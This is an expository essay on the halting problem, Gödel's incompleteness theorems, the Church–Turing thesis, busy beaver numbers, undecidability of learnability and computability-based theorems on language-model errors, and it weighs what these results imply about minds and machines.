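# The Halting Problem, the Limits of Machine Knowledge, and the Gödelian Arguments about the Human Mind

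## The halting problem, Gödel's theorems and the question about minds

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this correctly in every case. This result is one of a family of theorems about the limits of mechanical procedures. The best known are the two incompleteness theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have variously concluded from these theorems that some knowledge is beyond the reach of any machine, that the human mind is not a machine, that physics must contain something no computer can calculate, and that an AI system cannot keep improving itself. Readers need only a little of the mathematics to judge these conclusions, but they need to understand it precisely.

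The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a finite table of instructions and a tape of unlimited length. At each step it reads one square of the tape, may write a symbol there, and moves to an adjacent square. Given enough time, a Turing machine can carry out any program written in an ordinary programming language, so "program" and "Turing machine" are interchangeable here.

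Many halting questions are easy. A program that only prints one word will stop, and a program whose only instruction is to repeat itself will not. Others are as hard as open problems in mathematics. For example, a program could check each even number from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody knows whether it is. Running a program does not always settle the question, because a program that is still running after a billion years might stop later.

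### Why no program decides halting

A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input, or take a copy of itself. Suppose that a programmer had written a decider: a routine `halts(p, x)` that always returns an answer, "yes" if program `p` stops on input `x` and "no" if it does not. The programmer could then use it inside a second program, `q`:

```
program q(p):
    if halts(p, p) = "yes" then loop forever
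    else stop
```

When `q` runs on its own text, it first calls `halts(q, q)`. If the answer is "yes", `q` enters the loop and never stops. If the answer is "no", `q` stops at once. The answer is wrong in both cases, and by assumption the decider always returns one or the other, so no such decider can exist. The argument also shows how to construct, for any candidate decider, a particular program and input on which that candidate either returns a wrong answer or never answers.

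Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*, give the proof in this form and observe that it works for essentially any notion of computation. They also correct the usual attribution of the proof to Turing. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) described machines meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will keep printing digits forever, and then proved the same for whether it will ever print a given symbol. The second problem is equivalent to the halting problem, but the self-referential proof above is not in his paper. Hamkins and Nenu find that proof in a 1952 textbook by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

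A class of yes-or-no questions is "undecidable" if no single program answers all of them correctly. The term does not apply to an individual question, such as whether a particular program halts on a particular input, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers it correctly. Turing defined an uncomputable sequence of digits and wrote that, as far as anyone then knew, it might still be possible to calculate any chosen number of them, but that after enough digits "an essentially new method" would be necessary. Much of the later dispute about minds concerns where such new methods come from.

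Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's input–output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no program can determine, for every program it is given, whether that program returns zero on all inputs.

### From halting to incompleteness

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, with proofs that a program can check. Examples include Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, and ZFC, a set theory that suffices for all ordinary mathematics. Because proofs can be checked this way, a program can go through all possible texts in order of length and list the theorem proved by each valid proof, so every theorem of the system eventually appears.

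Such a system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may still prove false statements.

Incompleteness follows from the halting theorem in a few lines. Suppose that a sound formal system settled every halting question: for every program `p` and input `x`, it proved either "`p` stops on `x`" or "`p` never stops on `x`". Then a program could decide halting by listing the system's proofs until it found one of the two statements. It would always find one, and that statement would be true because the system is sound. Since no program decides halting, no such system exists. Turing used the same search through proofs in 1936, but he applied it to the question of which formulas are provable in logic, not to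 halting.

If a sound system with a modest amount of arithmetic cannot settle whether a program halts, the program never stops. When a program stops, the record of its run is a finite calculation that the system can verify line by line.

One can even write down a specific truth that the system misses. Let F be a formal system with enough arithmetic to verify finite runs, and take this program:

```
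program d(p):
    go through the proofs of F one by one
    stop on finding a proof that p never stops on input p
```

Let G be the statement that `d` never stops when its input is `d`. Suppose that `d` does stop on itself. It stops only if it finds a proof of G, so F proves G. But F can verify the finite run, so it also proves that `d` stops, which is the negation of G. F is then inconsistent. So if F is consistent, `d` runs forever on itself and G is true. In that case F does not prove G, because `d` would have found the proof and stopped.

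G is a version of the *Gödel sentence* of F. Gödel, working before modern computer programs existed, assigned numbers to formulas and proofs and used them to construct a statement of arithmetic. F proves that this statement is equivalent to the statement's own unprovability in F. People often describe the sentence as saying that it is itself unprovable. The entry *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution with that description, since the construction shows only that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value.

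Gödel's *first incompleteness theorem*, in the form that the logician J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, states that any consistent formal system containing a certain amount of elementary arithmetic leaves some statement of its own language neither proved nor refuted. Gödel's own proof had assumed slightly more than consistency, because a consistent system can prove false statements about halting. For example, suppose we add the negation of G to a consistent system F as a new axiom. The enlarged system is still consistent, since F could not prove G, but it is unsound, because it proves that `d` stops on itself when `d` never does.

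The argument that G is true had an "if" in it: *if F is consistent*, then G is true. That whole argument is elementary enough for F itself to carry out. In symbols, with Con(F) for the arithmetical statement that F is consistent,

F proves: Con(F) → G.

The *second incompleteness theorem* follows immediately. If F could also prove Con(F), it could derive G, which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, likewise explains that the proof of the second theorem essentially involves proving within the system that if the system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence holds.

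The condition that F is consistent is important, but popular accounts can easily leave it out. A mathematician who has followed Gödel's proof can conclude "if F is consistent, then G", and a machine that prints the theorems of F will eventually print the same statement. To assert G without the "if", the mathematician also needs a reason to believe that F is consistent. Most mathematicians think they have one for a familiar system such as Peano arithmetic, but they might not have one for a system whose theorems matched everything they themselves could ever prove.

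Both theorems are about provability in a particular system. They do not show that there are truths nobody can prove by any means. G becomes provable if it is added as an axiom, and there are less trivial ways to prove it. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes the one Gödel had in mind. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, which also covers properties of numbers, can prove it. Second-order arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency either, but third-order arithmetic can, and so on.

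Gödel's theorems apply only to theories that can represent enough arithmetic to describe computations. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is too weak for this, and it is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every statement in its language. Euclidean geometry, in the standard first-order form that the logician Alfred Tarski studied, is also complete. A program can decide every question in both theories.

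### The Church–Turing thesis and its physical cousin

Turing machines are defined mathematically, so theorems about them apply to the world only given some claim about what the definition captures. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently reached the original claim, now called the *Church–Turing thesis*, in the mid-1930s. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person can calculate by an effective method. A method is *effective* if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps when carried out without error, in principle needs no equipment beyond pencil and paper, and requires no insight or ingenuity.

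The "computer" in Turing's paper is a human clerk, and his case for the thesis starts from what a clerk can do. He supposed that the clerk uses finitely many symbols and has finitely many relevant states of mind, since with infinitely many of either, some would be too alike to tell apart. The clerk can also take in only so many squares of paper at a glance. Turing's example was that nobody can see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Each of the smallest steps in the clerk's work changes a symbol or shifts attention a short distance. Because each step depends only on the symbols in view and the current state of mind, a machine with a finite table can do the same work.

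Church had started from entirely different definitions, but they picked out exactly the same functions as Turing's. That agreement persuaded many logicians. Gödel had found Church's proposal unsatisfactory, but Turing's analysis convinced him. The thesis is still not a theorem in the ordinary sense, because it equates a formal definition with an informal idea.

A different claim is that no physical process can compute what a Turing machine cannot. The logician Robin Gandy separated the two claims in 1980 and pointed out that a claim of this second kind fails for some imaginary machines that obey Newtonian mechanics, which sets no limit on how fast signals can travel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) adds that the agreement between Church's and Turing's definitions is no evidence for the physical claim, because those definitions were all attempts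 to analyse calculation by a person following rules. Piccinini's *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (2011) likewise distinguishes a mathematical thesis, which the original arguments support, from a physical one.

So the halting theorem alone rules out only a Turing machine that decides halting, not every device that might. A device that computed a function that no Turing machine can compute would perform *hypercomputation*, and whether the laws of nature allow one is a question for physics. Anyone who uses the halting theorem to limit all possible machines is relying on the physical thesis, which may well be true. Nothing in ordinary computing gives reason to doubt it.

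### Mechanism as a claim about outputs

"The mind is a machine" can mean many things, most of them too vague for a theorem to apply to. Logicians argue about a narrow version called *mechanism*, the thesis that the mathematical statements an idealised human mind can establish are exactly those that some Turing machine can produce. An *idealised mind* is a human mind imagined without limits of lifespan, memory or attention. A statement is *absolutely provable* if such a mind could prove it by any means, not only within one fixed formal system.

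The idealisation is needed because mechanism in this sense would be trivially true of real people. A real person asserts finitely many statements in a lifetime, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. But the idealisation is severe. In Koellner's version, the idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, and most of these contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants this for the sake of argument, to give the opponents of mechanism every chance, but doubts whether it is legitimate.

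Stated this way, mechanism compares only two sets of statements. The idealised mind and some Turing machine might produce the same theorems though a brain works nothing like a machine with a tape, just as a person and a pocket calculator may multiply numbers by different methods and get the same answers. Evidence about neurons, creativity or feeling therefore does not count directly for or against the thesis. Koellner uses "the mind can be mechanized" as shorthand for the thesis, but says he does not offer the thesis as an account of what that phrase means.

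The thesis also requires only that some machine matches the idealised mind, even if no one could recognise it, so a mechanist need not be able to produce the program. An opponent has to show that *every* Turing machine differs from the idealised mind, though one difference for each machine would be enough.

Gödel's first theorem supplies, for every consistent system, a truth the system cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human being can see this truth where the machine cannot, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books of 1989 and 1994, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* recounts. Because the theorem applies only if the system is consistent, the argument depends on whether a reasoner, human or mechanical, can know that all of its own reasoning is sound, or at least consistent. If people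 can know this of themselves, they may have a premise that no consistent formal system can prove about itself. If they cannot, their position looks much like the machine's.

A second question is whether any physical process is uncomputable. Someone who rejects mechanism but believes that the brain produces human thought seems committed to a brain process that no Turing machine could simulate. The answer also affects how far the halting theorem limits machines, since the theorem would not apply to a computer built on such a process.

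The remaining question concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system makes a better version of itself, which does the same in turn. If a machine must prove that a change to itself is good before it can improve, the second incompleteness theorem is a real obstacle. A consistent system that proved the soundness of a successor able to prove everything the original can, and perhaps more, would also prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. If trial, testing and ordinary evidence are enough, the obstacle may hardly matter in practice.

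## The view that undecidability bounds what any machine can know

Turing proved that no program decides halting, but it does not follow directly that there are truths no machine can know. Some version of that conclusion may be right, though a defender of it has to address two problems. First, the theorem shows only that every candidate decider gives a wrong answer, or no answer, about some program, and a machine could avoid wrong answers by sometimes giving none. Second, undecidability is a property of a whole class of questions, so it does not by itself show that any particular fact is unknowable.

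### Deciders that may abstain

Suppose that a routine `h(p, x)` answers "stops", "never stops" or "don't know", and that it is never wrong. A programmer can use it inside another program:

```
program r(p):
    if h(p, p) = "never stops" then stop
    else loop forever
```

Suppose `r` runs on its own text. If `h` answered "never stops", `r` would stop, and if `h` answered "stops", `r` would loop forever, so either answer would be wrong. Since `h` is never wrong, it must answer "don't know", and `r` then loops forever. So there is a program that never stops and on which `h` abstains. The result is the same if `h` sometimes abstains by never returning, because `r` then waits forever.

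A programmer cannot remove the abstentions by listing them, either. Suppose that `h` failed to recognise only finitely many of the programs that never stop. The programmer could store those in a table and, for any other program, run the program and `h` on it in parallel. Either the program would stop or `h` would classify it as never stopping, so halting would be decidable, which it is not. Every decider that is never wrong therefore fails to recognise infinitely many programs that run forever.

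Undecidability prevents a routine from settling every case, but it doesn't force the routine to give wrong answers. A routine that always answers "don't know" is never wrong, and useful routines settle some cases but not all. The limit also applies to each method separately. Someone who knows that `h` is never wrong can work out that `r` runs forever on itself and add that fact to `h`. The improved routine will still be unable to settle some other program.

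### Single facts and fixed axioms

Every method for deciding whether programs halt fails on some program, but it does not follow that every method fails on the same program. For any single halting question, including the one about the Goldbach search in the previous section, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer. The halting theorem therefore does not make any single answer impossible for a machine to produce.

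A defender of the limit can fairly reply that printing a right answer is not the same as knowing it. The trivial program gives no reason for its answer, and nobody knows which of the two is right. Mathematicians usually require a proof from stated axioms as the reason, and by that standard the limit does apply to single facts. For any sound formal system with enough arithmetic, the previous section constructed a particular program that never stops, although the system cannot prove that it never stops.

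That fact is unprovable only in that system, and a stronger system may prove it. To establish a limit on all machines, the defender needs an argument that also covers a machine that keeps adding axioms. The program `d` from the previous section can be adapted to give one. Suppose a program, by any method, prints statements of the form "`p` never stops on input `x`" and never prints a false one. If `d` searches this output instead of the proofs of a formal system, then `d` never stops on its own text, for much the same reason as before, and the first program never prints that truth. A machine that adds axioms by a programmed procedure is still one program, so the argument applies to everything it will ever print.

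The strongest form of the view seems to be that, for every machine that asserts only truths about halting, there is a particular truth about halting that it never asserts. The argument assumes that the machine works from its own program, without new outside information such as somebody else's proof. It also assumes that the machine never makes a mistake, so it does not cover a learner that can revise its answers.

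### Busy beaver numbers

Mathematicians can use the *busy beaver numbers* to see where these limits begin to affect actual programs. The numbers come from a game that Tibor Radó proposed in 1962. Every Turing machine that has *n* states (the rows of its instruction table) and uses only the symbols 0 and 1 is started on a tape of zeros. Among the machines that eventually stop, BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any of them takes. This maximum always exists because there are finitely many machines for each *n*. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

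No program computes BB(*n*) for every *n*. Scott Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* proves the stronger result that no program computes even an upper bound. If a program computed a function *f* with *f*(*n*) at least as large as BB(*n*) for every *n*, one could find out whether an *n*-state machine halts by running it for *f*(*n*) steps. A machine still running after that would never halt. This procedure would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

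Some particular values can still be proved. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. The following year Allen Brady, who had established the value of BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove that this number is BB(5). An online collaboration called bbchallenge, most of whose contributors have no academic post, proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof, which is written in the proof assistant Coq, software that checks every step of a formal proof.

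There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but most of them differ only in instructions that they never reach or in the names of their states. The proof therefore starts with an empty instruction table, runs the machine until it reaches a missing instruction, and then branches into every distinct way of filling it in. This leaves 181,385,789 machines. Each one goes through a series of deciders, which are working examples of the routine `h`. The deciders return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN, and Coq verifies that they are never wrong.

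The five-state machines that stop were easy to identify, because they all stop soon enough for a computer to simulate them, but showing that a machine runs forever takes an argument. Most of the deciders look for a set of configurations (combinations of tape contents, head position and state) that includes the starting configuration, that no step leads out of, and in which the machine never stops. For example, if a machine in its first state responds to a 0 by moving right and staying in that state, it will only meet more zeros, so it never stops.

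The deciders left 13 machines unresolved, and contributors wrote a separate proof for each. One of the 13 settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq. A contributor known as mxdys assembled the full proof in the spring of 2024. A reader who trusts Coq can verify the result by checking only the theorem's statement and definitions, in a 121-line file.

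So although no single decider handled every machine, people and computers together completely settled a finite list of halting questions by adding new methods for the machines that the old ones missed. Six-state machines raise much harder questions. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin edited by volunteers, reported 1,064 undecided six-state machines at the end of July 2026. One of the hardest is Antihydra, which computes a sequence of numbers starting with 8. If a number *x* in the sequence is even, the next is 3*x*/2, and if it is odd, the next is (3*x* − 1)/2. Antihydra halts if and only if at some point the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

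Blanchard and colleagues estimate the chance that Antihydra ever stops at about 10 to the power of minus 224 million, assuming that odd and even numbers occur as if at random. Hardly anyone expects it to stop, but nobody has proved that it runs forever. Whether people already know that it does depends on whether knowledge requires proof. The argument from fixed axioms works only if knowledge does require proof, since anyone can have strong evidence for a statement that a formal system cannot prove.

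AI can make progress on the remaining machines too. The September 2026 bulletin on BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of that month's progress on six-state machines to AI solvers.

### A machine that ZFC cannot prove runs forever

For large enough *n*, the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC) do not settle BB(*n*). This is because a machine can list every possible proof in ZFC and stop only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. Such a proof would amount to a proof in ZFC of its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

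Let *n* be the number of states in this machine. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove any statement of the form "BB(*n*) = *k*". Given such a proof, one could run the machine for *k* steps and record that it had not stopped. ZFC can verify this finite calculation, and combining it with the value of BB(*n*) would let ZFC prove that the machine never stops. The same holds for every larger number of states, because adding unused states to a machine does not change what it does.

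Programmers have tried to build such a machine with as few states as possible. They write the search in a higher-level language, compile it into Turing machine instructions and look for savings. In May 2016 Adam Yedidia and Aaronson published a machine with 7,910 states, which tests a statement about graphs instead of searching through proofs. It relies on an unpublished result and on the consistency of a system stronger than ZFC. Stefan O'Rear's machine of the same month searches for a contradiction directly and needs only 748 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025, and four further improvements followed in October 2026. Two of the four discoverers worked with ChatGPT. The smallest machine listed there has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026 and formalised the result with Claude.

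The smallest number of states for which ZFC cannot determine the busy beaver number is therefore between 6 and 215, since the proof for five states can be carried out in ZFC. It may be near the bottom of that range. Aaronson conjectured in his survey that ZFC cannot determine BB(20), and he later considered lowering the conjecture to as few as seven states in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*.

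Independence from ZFC does not make these values unknowable in principle. Anyone who accepts the consistency of ZFC as a further axiom can prove that the 215-state machine runs forever, and most mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent. But this helps only with that machine, and a formal system can settle only finitely many busy beaver numbers. Aaronson points out that even if some reasonable extension of ZFC settled each value, there could be no systematic way to find the extensions, because a program could use it to compute BB(*n*). Each new value may need what he calls "fresh insights and ultimately even fresh axioms". Lucas and Penrose raised the question of whether people can supply these in a way that no machine could.

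### Deciding whether something can be learned

Modern AI systems learn from examples, so it matters whether undecidability also affects learning. The best-known result of this sort, which is unrelated to halting, comes from Ben-David and colleagues (2019). They studied *estimating the maximum*, a task in which a learner sees random samples from an unknown source and must choose, from a given family of sets, one that captures nearly as much of the source's probability as possible. They showed that for one such family, the standard axioms of set theory do not determine whether any learner can succeed.

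The difficulty comes from the sizes of infinite sets. If the samples are whole numbers and the learner may choose any finite set, it can simply take the largest number in the sample and choose all the whole numbers up to it. With enough samples, this set almost certainly covers most of what the source will produce. The method fails for real numbers, because infinitely many of them lie below any positive one. Whether a cleverer method exists depends on the *continuum hypothesis*, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If the hypothesis is true, such a method exists, but ZFC, if consistent, neither proves nor refutes the hypothesis.

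This learner is a mathematical function that need not be computable, and it works on real numbers with infinitely many digits. The problem does not arise for a digital computer, which stores numbers to a fixed precision. Abstaining has little relevance here. A mathematician who declines to say whether the task is learnable makes no mistake, but the result does not concern mistakes by a machine.

Caro (2021), in *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability*, uses only whole numbers and computable objects, and there the link with halting is direct. One of his settings is a standard model of learning from labelled examples, in which a class of yes-or-no rules is learnable if some learner, given enough random examples, will very probably find a rule almost as accurate as the best in the class. A class is learnable in this sense if and only if its *VC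 dimension* is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the rules in the class produce every possible pattern of answers.

The test is exact, but no program can apply it to every class. For any Turing machine M, Caro constructs a class of rules that depends on how M runs. In outline, the rules can label inputs freely only until M stops. If M stops, the class contains finitely many rules and is learnable. If M runs forever, the rules can produce every pattern of labels on sets of any size, so the class is not learnable. A program that decided learnability would therefore decide halting. Caro also constructs a similar class that depends on the consistency of a formal system, and this class is learnable although the system cannot prove it.

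Caro's theorem limits programs that decide whether a class of rules is learnable, not programs that learn the rules. A deciding program that may abstain can avoid every error, but it has to abstain on some classes, just as `h` does on some programs. Engineers rarely ask whether a class is learnable. A neural network of fixed size with fixed-precision parameters can represent only finitely many rules, so its class is learnable. Its designers care about how many examples it needs and how well it does on data held back from training, and they can measure both.

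### Theorems on inevitable error in language models

Several recent papers claim that large language models must *hallucinate*, or produce false statements, however large they become. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) were the first to argue this from computability theory, and others have since extended their work. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives two arguments that rest on quite different assumptions.

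The argument starts with any list of models that a program can generate and a list of all possible questions. It defines the "true answer" to question number *i* as something other than what model number *i* replies, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. These true answers are constructed to disagree with the models and describe nothing about the world. They are also computable, so some other program gets every question right. The argument shows that no such list contains a perfect model for every possible truth, which is a much weaker claim than that a model must be wrong about history or medicine. Abstaining does not help, but only because the definition counts "don't know" as a wrong answer.

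Mohsin and colleagues also state that each model on the list errs on infinitely many inputs, but their printed proof does not establish this. It assigns question *k* to the model whose number is the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so the proof guarantees only one error per model. The theorem still holds, because assigning questions to models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on makes every model come up infinitely often.

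Their other argument uses the halting problem. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" to every question about whether a program stops, and is wrong about only finitely many. Adding a table of correct answers for those programs would let the model decide halting, which is impossible. So the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. The proof is sound, and each program does either stop or not. But the proof assumes that the model always answers yes or no, so it doesn't apply to a model that can reply "don't know".

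In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) extend the halting argument to models that give each answer with some probability. They show that every such model gives the right answer at most half the probability in infinitely many cases. Otherwise, a program could decide halting by choosing the model's more likely answer. They count a refusal as a failure, so their result also allows for a model that is always honest but sometimes declines to answer.

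Shi and colleagues also propose that a model could escape the limit completely by looking up answers in an external source. They represent this source as an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of a given kind, even an undecidable kind. A model with such a device would make no errors. But a real retrieval system is a program that searches stored documents, so a model that uses one is still computable, and the halting theorem still applies to it. Retrieval can supply a proof that somebody has already found, but not a general method for deciding halting.

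The theorems also give no error rate. A model with a large enough table could answer correctly about every program short enough for a person to write, and still be wrong about infinitely many longer ones. Mohsin and colleagues identify a more ordinary cause of false statements, which is that many tests give a model no more credit for admitting uncertainty than for a wrong answer, and so encourage it to guess. Developers can change this scoring even though the halting problem is undecidable.

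### The objection from finite memory

Real computers lack the unlimited tape of a Turing machine, and halting is decidable for a machine with a fixed amount of memory. A machine with *N* bits of memory, including everything in its processor, has 2ᴺ possible configurations. If it receives no outside input, each configuration determines the next, so a machine that repeats a configuration is in a loop and will never stop. A machine still running after 2ᴺ steps must have repeated a configuration, so running it for that many steps is enough to decide whether it ever stops.

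The procedure is correct but useless for all but the smallest machines. A computer that had tested 10¹⁸ steps per second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵ steps. That is enough to exhaust the configurations of 118 bits of memory, or less than 15 bytes. One kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ configurations, and the number of configurations for a laptop with 16 gigabytes has more than 41 billion digits.

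The worst case also comes up in practice. One five-state machine starts repeating itself only after 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the same supercomputer would need about 10²⁶ years to reach that point. Contributors to bbchallenge proved that the machine never halts by working out what it does instead of running it that long. Finding that kind of proof is the hard part of the halting problem, and a limit on memory does not make it easier.

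A version of Turing's argument also still works after this change. Suppose a decider were correct about every program that fits in *N* bits, and itself fitted in noticeably fewer. A programmer could build the contrary program `q` from the previous section around it, and `q` would still fit in *N* bits, so the decider would be wrong about it. A decider for machines of a given size therefore needs about as much memory as the machines it analyzes, or more.

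A limit on memory also changes the question. With fixed memory, the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture eventually reaches a number too large to store, so running it cannot show whether a larger number is a counterexample. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that BB(6) is too large to write in ordinary decimal notation, even with a digit on every atom in the cosmos. No physical computer could run the current record holder among six-state machines to the end, but mathematicians have proved that it stops.

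Still, the objection is right that, strictly speaking, the halting theorem does not imply that there are undecidable questions about the behaviour of an actual computer. Engineers check small controllers and communication protocols by going through every configuration the system can reach. For larger systems the obstacle is the time and memory required, which depend on the particular program. Programmers can usually write a program so that it is easy to prove that it stops, for instance by giving every loop a fixed number of repetitions. Anyone who claims that a particular AI system cannot know some fact about another computer therefore needs an argument about time, memory or evidence as well as Turing's theorem.

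## The view that a fallible learner escapes much of the limit

The limits in the previous section mostly apply to machines that never assert a falsehood, a condition Turing thought mattered a great deal. In February 1947, near the end of a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on the electronic computer he was designing (reprinted in *The Essential Turing*, 2004), he discussed an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. For certain logical systems, no machine can separate the provable formulas from the unprovable ones with certainty, so a machine built to do this must fail to answer for some formulas. A mathematician given one of those formulas would look for new methods of proof and, according to the objection, ought to reach a decision eventually.

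Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. Its designer could let it give occasional wrong answers instead of no answer. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, and people forgive them and let them try again, but would probably not do the same for a machine. Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems do not limit how much intelligence a machine can show if no one claims it is infallible.

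A fallible learner gains from being able to correct its mistakes. Being allowed to make them helps little on its own, since a machine that answers at random also makes mistakes.

### Answers that are right in the end

In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam separately studied programs that may change their answers. A question is *computable in the limit* if some program answers it, changes its answer at most finitely many times and ends on the right one, without signalling that it has. The halting problem is computable in the limit, and the program is very short:

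```
program g(p, x):
    print "runs forever"
    run p on x, one step at a time
    if p stops, print "stops"
```

The current answer is whatever `g` printed last. Suppose a program starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 7, it goes through 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2, and reaches 1 in the sixteenth round. The answer is wrongly "runs forever" for the first fifteen rounds, and correctly "stops" from the sixteenth on. Starting from 0, the program halves 0 forever, so the answer "runs forever" is right from the beginning and never changes.

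The proof that `g` always ends on the right answer has the same two cases. If `p` stops on `x`, it does so after finitely many steps, and `g` then changes its answer to "stops" and keeps it. If `p` never stops, `g` never changes its first answer, which is true. The method works because a program can always check whether another program stops within a given number of steps. *Limits of Computational Learning* (Kötzing, 2012) lists this fact among the basic theorems of the subject.

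However, nobody can tell from the output when the answer has become final. After fifteen rounds, the outputs for 7 and 0 are identical. A cleverer program could notice that 0 repeats, but no improvement works in every case. If some version of `g` always signalled when its answer was final, a programmer could wait for the signal, read the answer and so solve the halting problem.

A deadline would not help either. After BB(*n*) steps, `g` has the right answer for every *n*-state machine that starts on a tape of zeros, but no program can compute an upper bound on BB(*n*) for every *n*. A program can compute the busy beaver numbers in the limit by running all the *n*-state machines side by side and repeatedly printing the length of the longest run so far among those that have stopped. Mathematicians similarly had the right value of BB(5) for decades before they could prove it.

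### A question that stays out of reach

Some questions are too hard even for a program that may change its mind. One is whether a program stops on *every* input. Suppose that a guesser takes the text of any program and prints a series of answers, "every input" or "not every input", which always settles on the right one. A program can obtain its own text (this is Kleene's recursion theorem), so a programmer could write:

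```
program e(n):
    run the guesser on e's own text
    stop on finding an answer "not every input"
        that is the nth or later in the series
```

If the guesser settles on "every input", its last "not every input" comes at some point in the series. For any *n* beyond that point, `e` searches forever, so `e` does not stop on every input. If the guesser settles on "not every input", `e` finds a "not every input" guess for every *n*, so it stops on every input. The guesser is wrong in both cases, and it also fails if it never settles. Kötzing uses the same device to prove the weaker result that no program can translate the question about every input into an ordinary halting question.

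A learner can still answer "not every input" by default and switch briefly to "every input" each time it sees the program stop on the next input in order. If the program never stops on some input, the answers settle on "not every input". If it stops on all of them, the answers alternate forever. Allowing mistakes therefore greatly extends what a machine can learn, but it does not remove every limit. Turing's remark about machines that make no claim to infallibility is too generous if it means that theorems place no limits on them.

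### Whether convergence counts as knowledge

The philosopher Kevin Kelly has done the most to work out the value of this kind of success, in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) and later papers. He compares a program monitoring an unfinished computation to a scientist testing a general law. One counterexample refutes the law, but no number of favourable cases proves it, and the scientist accepts it without waiting for proof. Many philosophers think scientists approach the truth without ever declaring that they have reached it, and Kelly recommends the same attitude to uncomputable problems.

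An old objection to this view is that convergence doesn't constrain what a method does in the short run. A program that printed "stops" for the first trillion steps, whatever it saw, and only then started to behave like `g`, would also be right in the end. Kelly responds by preferring methods that change their answers no more often than the problem forces them to. For halting, this preference selects `g`. Consider a program that runs some guessing method on its own text and stops as soon as the method answers "runs forever". If the method never gave that answer, the program would run forever and the method would never be right about it. So the method must eventually answer "runs forever", at which point the program stops and the method has to switch to "stops". Every method that is always right in the end therefore changes its answer at least once on some program, and a method that begins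 with "stops" changes twice, while `g` never changes more than once.

This is a good reason to use `g`, but it doesn't give much support to any particular answer. In the fifteenth round, the answer "runs forever" is false for 7 and true for 0, and `g` has produced the same output for both. If knowledge requires evidence that distinguishes the true case from the false one, `g` does not provide knowledge that a program runs forever. Someone could count a true answer as knowledge if no later observation would overturn it. The answer for 0 meets that standard, but nobody could tell this from the output of `g`. The more demanding standard seems closer to what people usually mean, since few would say that mathematicians knew the value of BB(5) before they proved it.

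### Learning a function from examples

In a 1967 paper, Gold applied the same idea to learning. A learner sees input-output pairs from an unknown function one at a time, and after each pair it proposes a program that might compute the function. It succeeds if, whatever order the pairs come in, it settles on a correct program after finitely many mistakes. Gold proved that no algorithm succeeds for every function that a program can compute on all inputs. For any learner, one can construct a function that makes it change its proposed program infinitely often.

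Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, show that a little information about running time removes this obstacle. If the learner knows that the unknown function belongs to a class with a computable time limit, such as the functions computable in polynomial time, examples of inputs and outputs are enough. Without such a limit, the examples are enough if each comes with a rough upper bound on its running time. They imagine a robot that types an input into a terminal and measures how long the answer takes.

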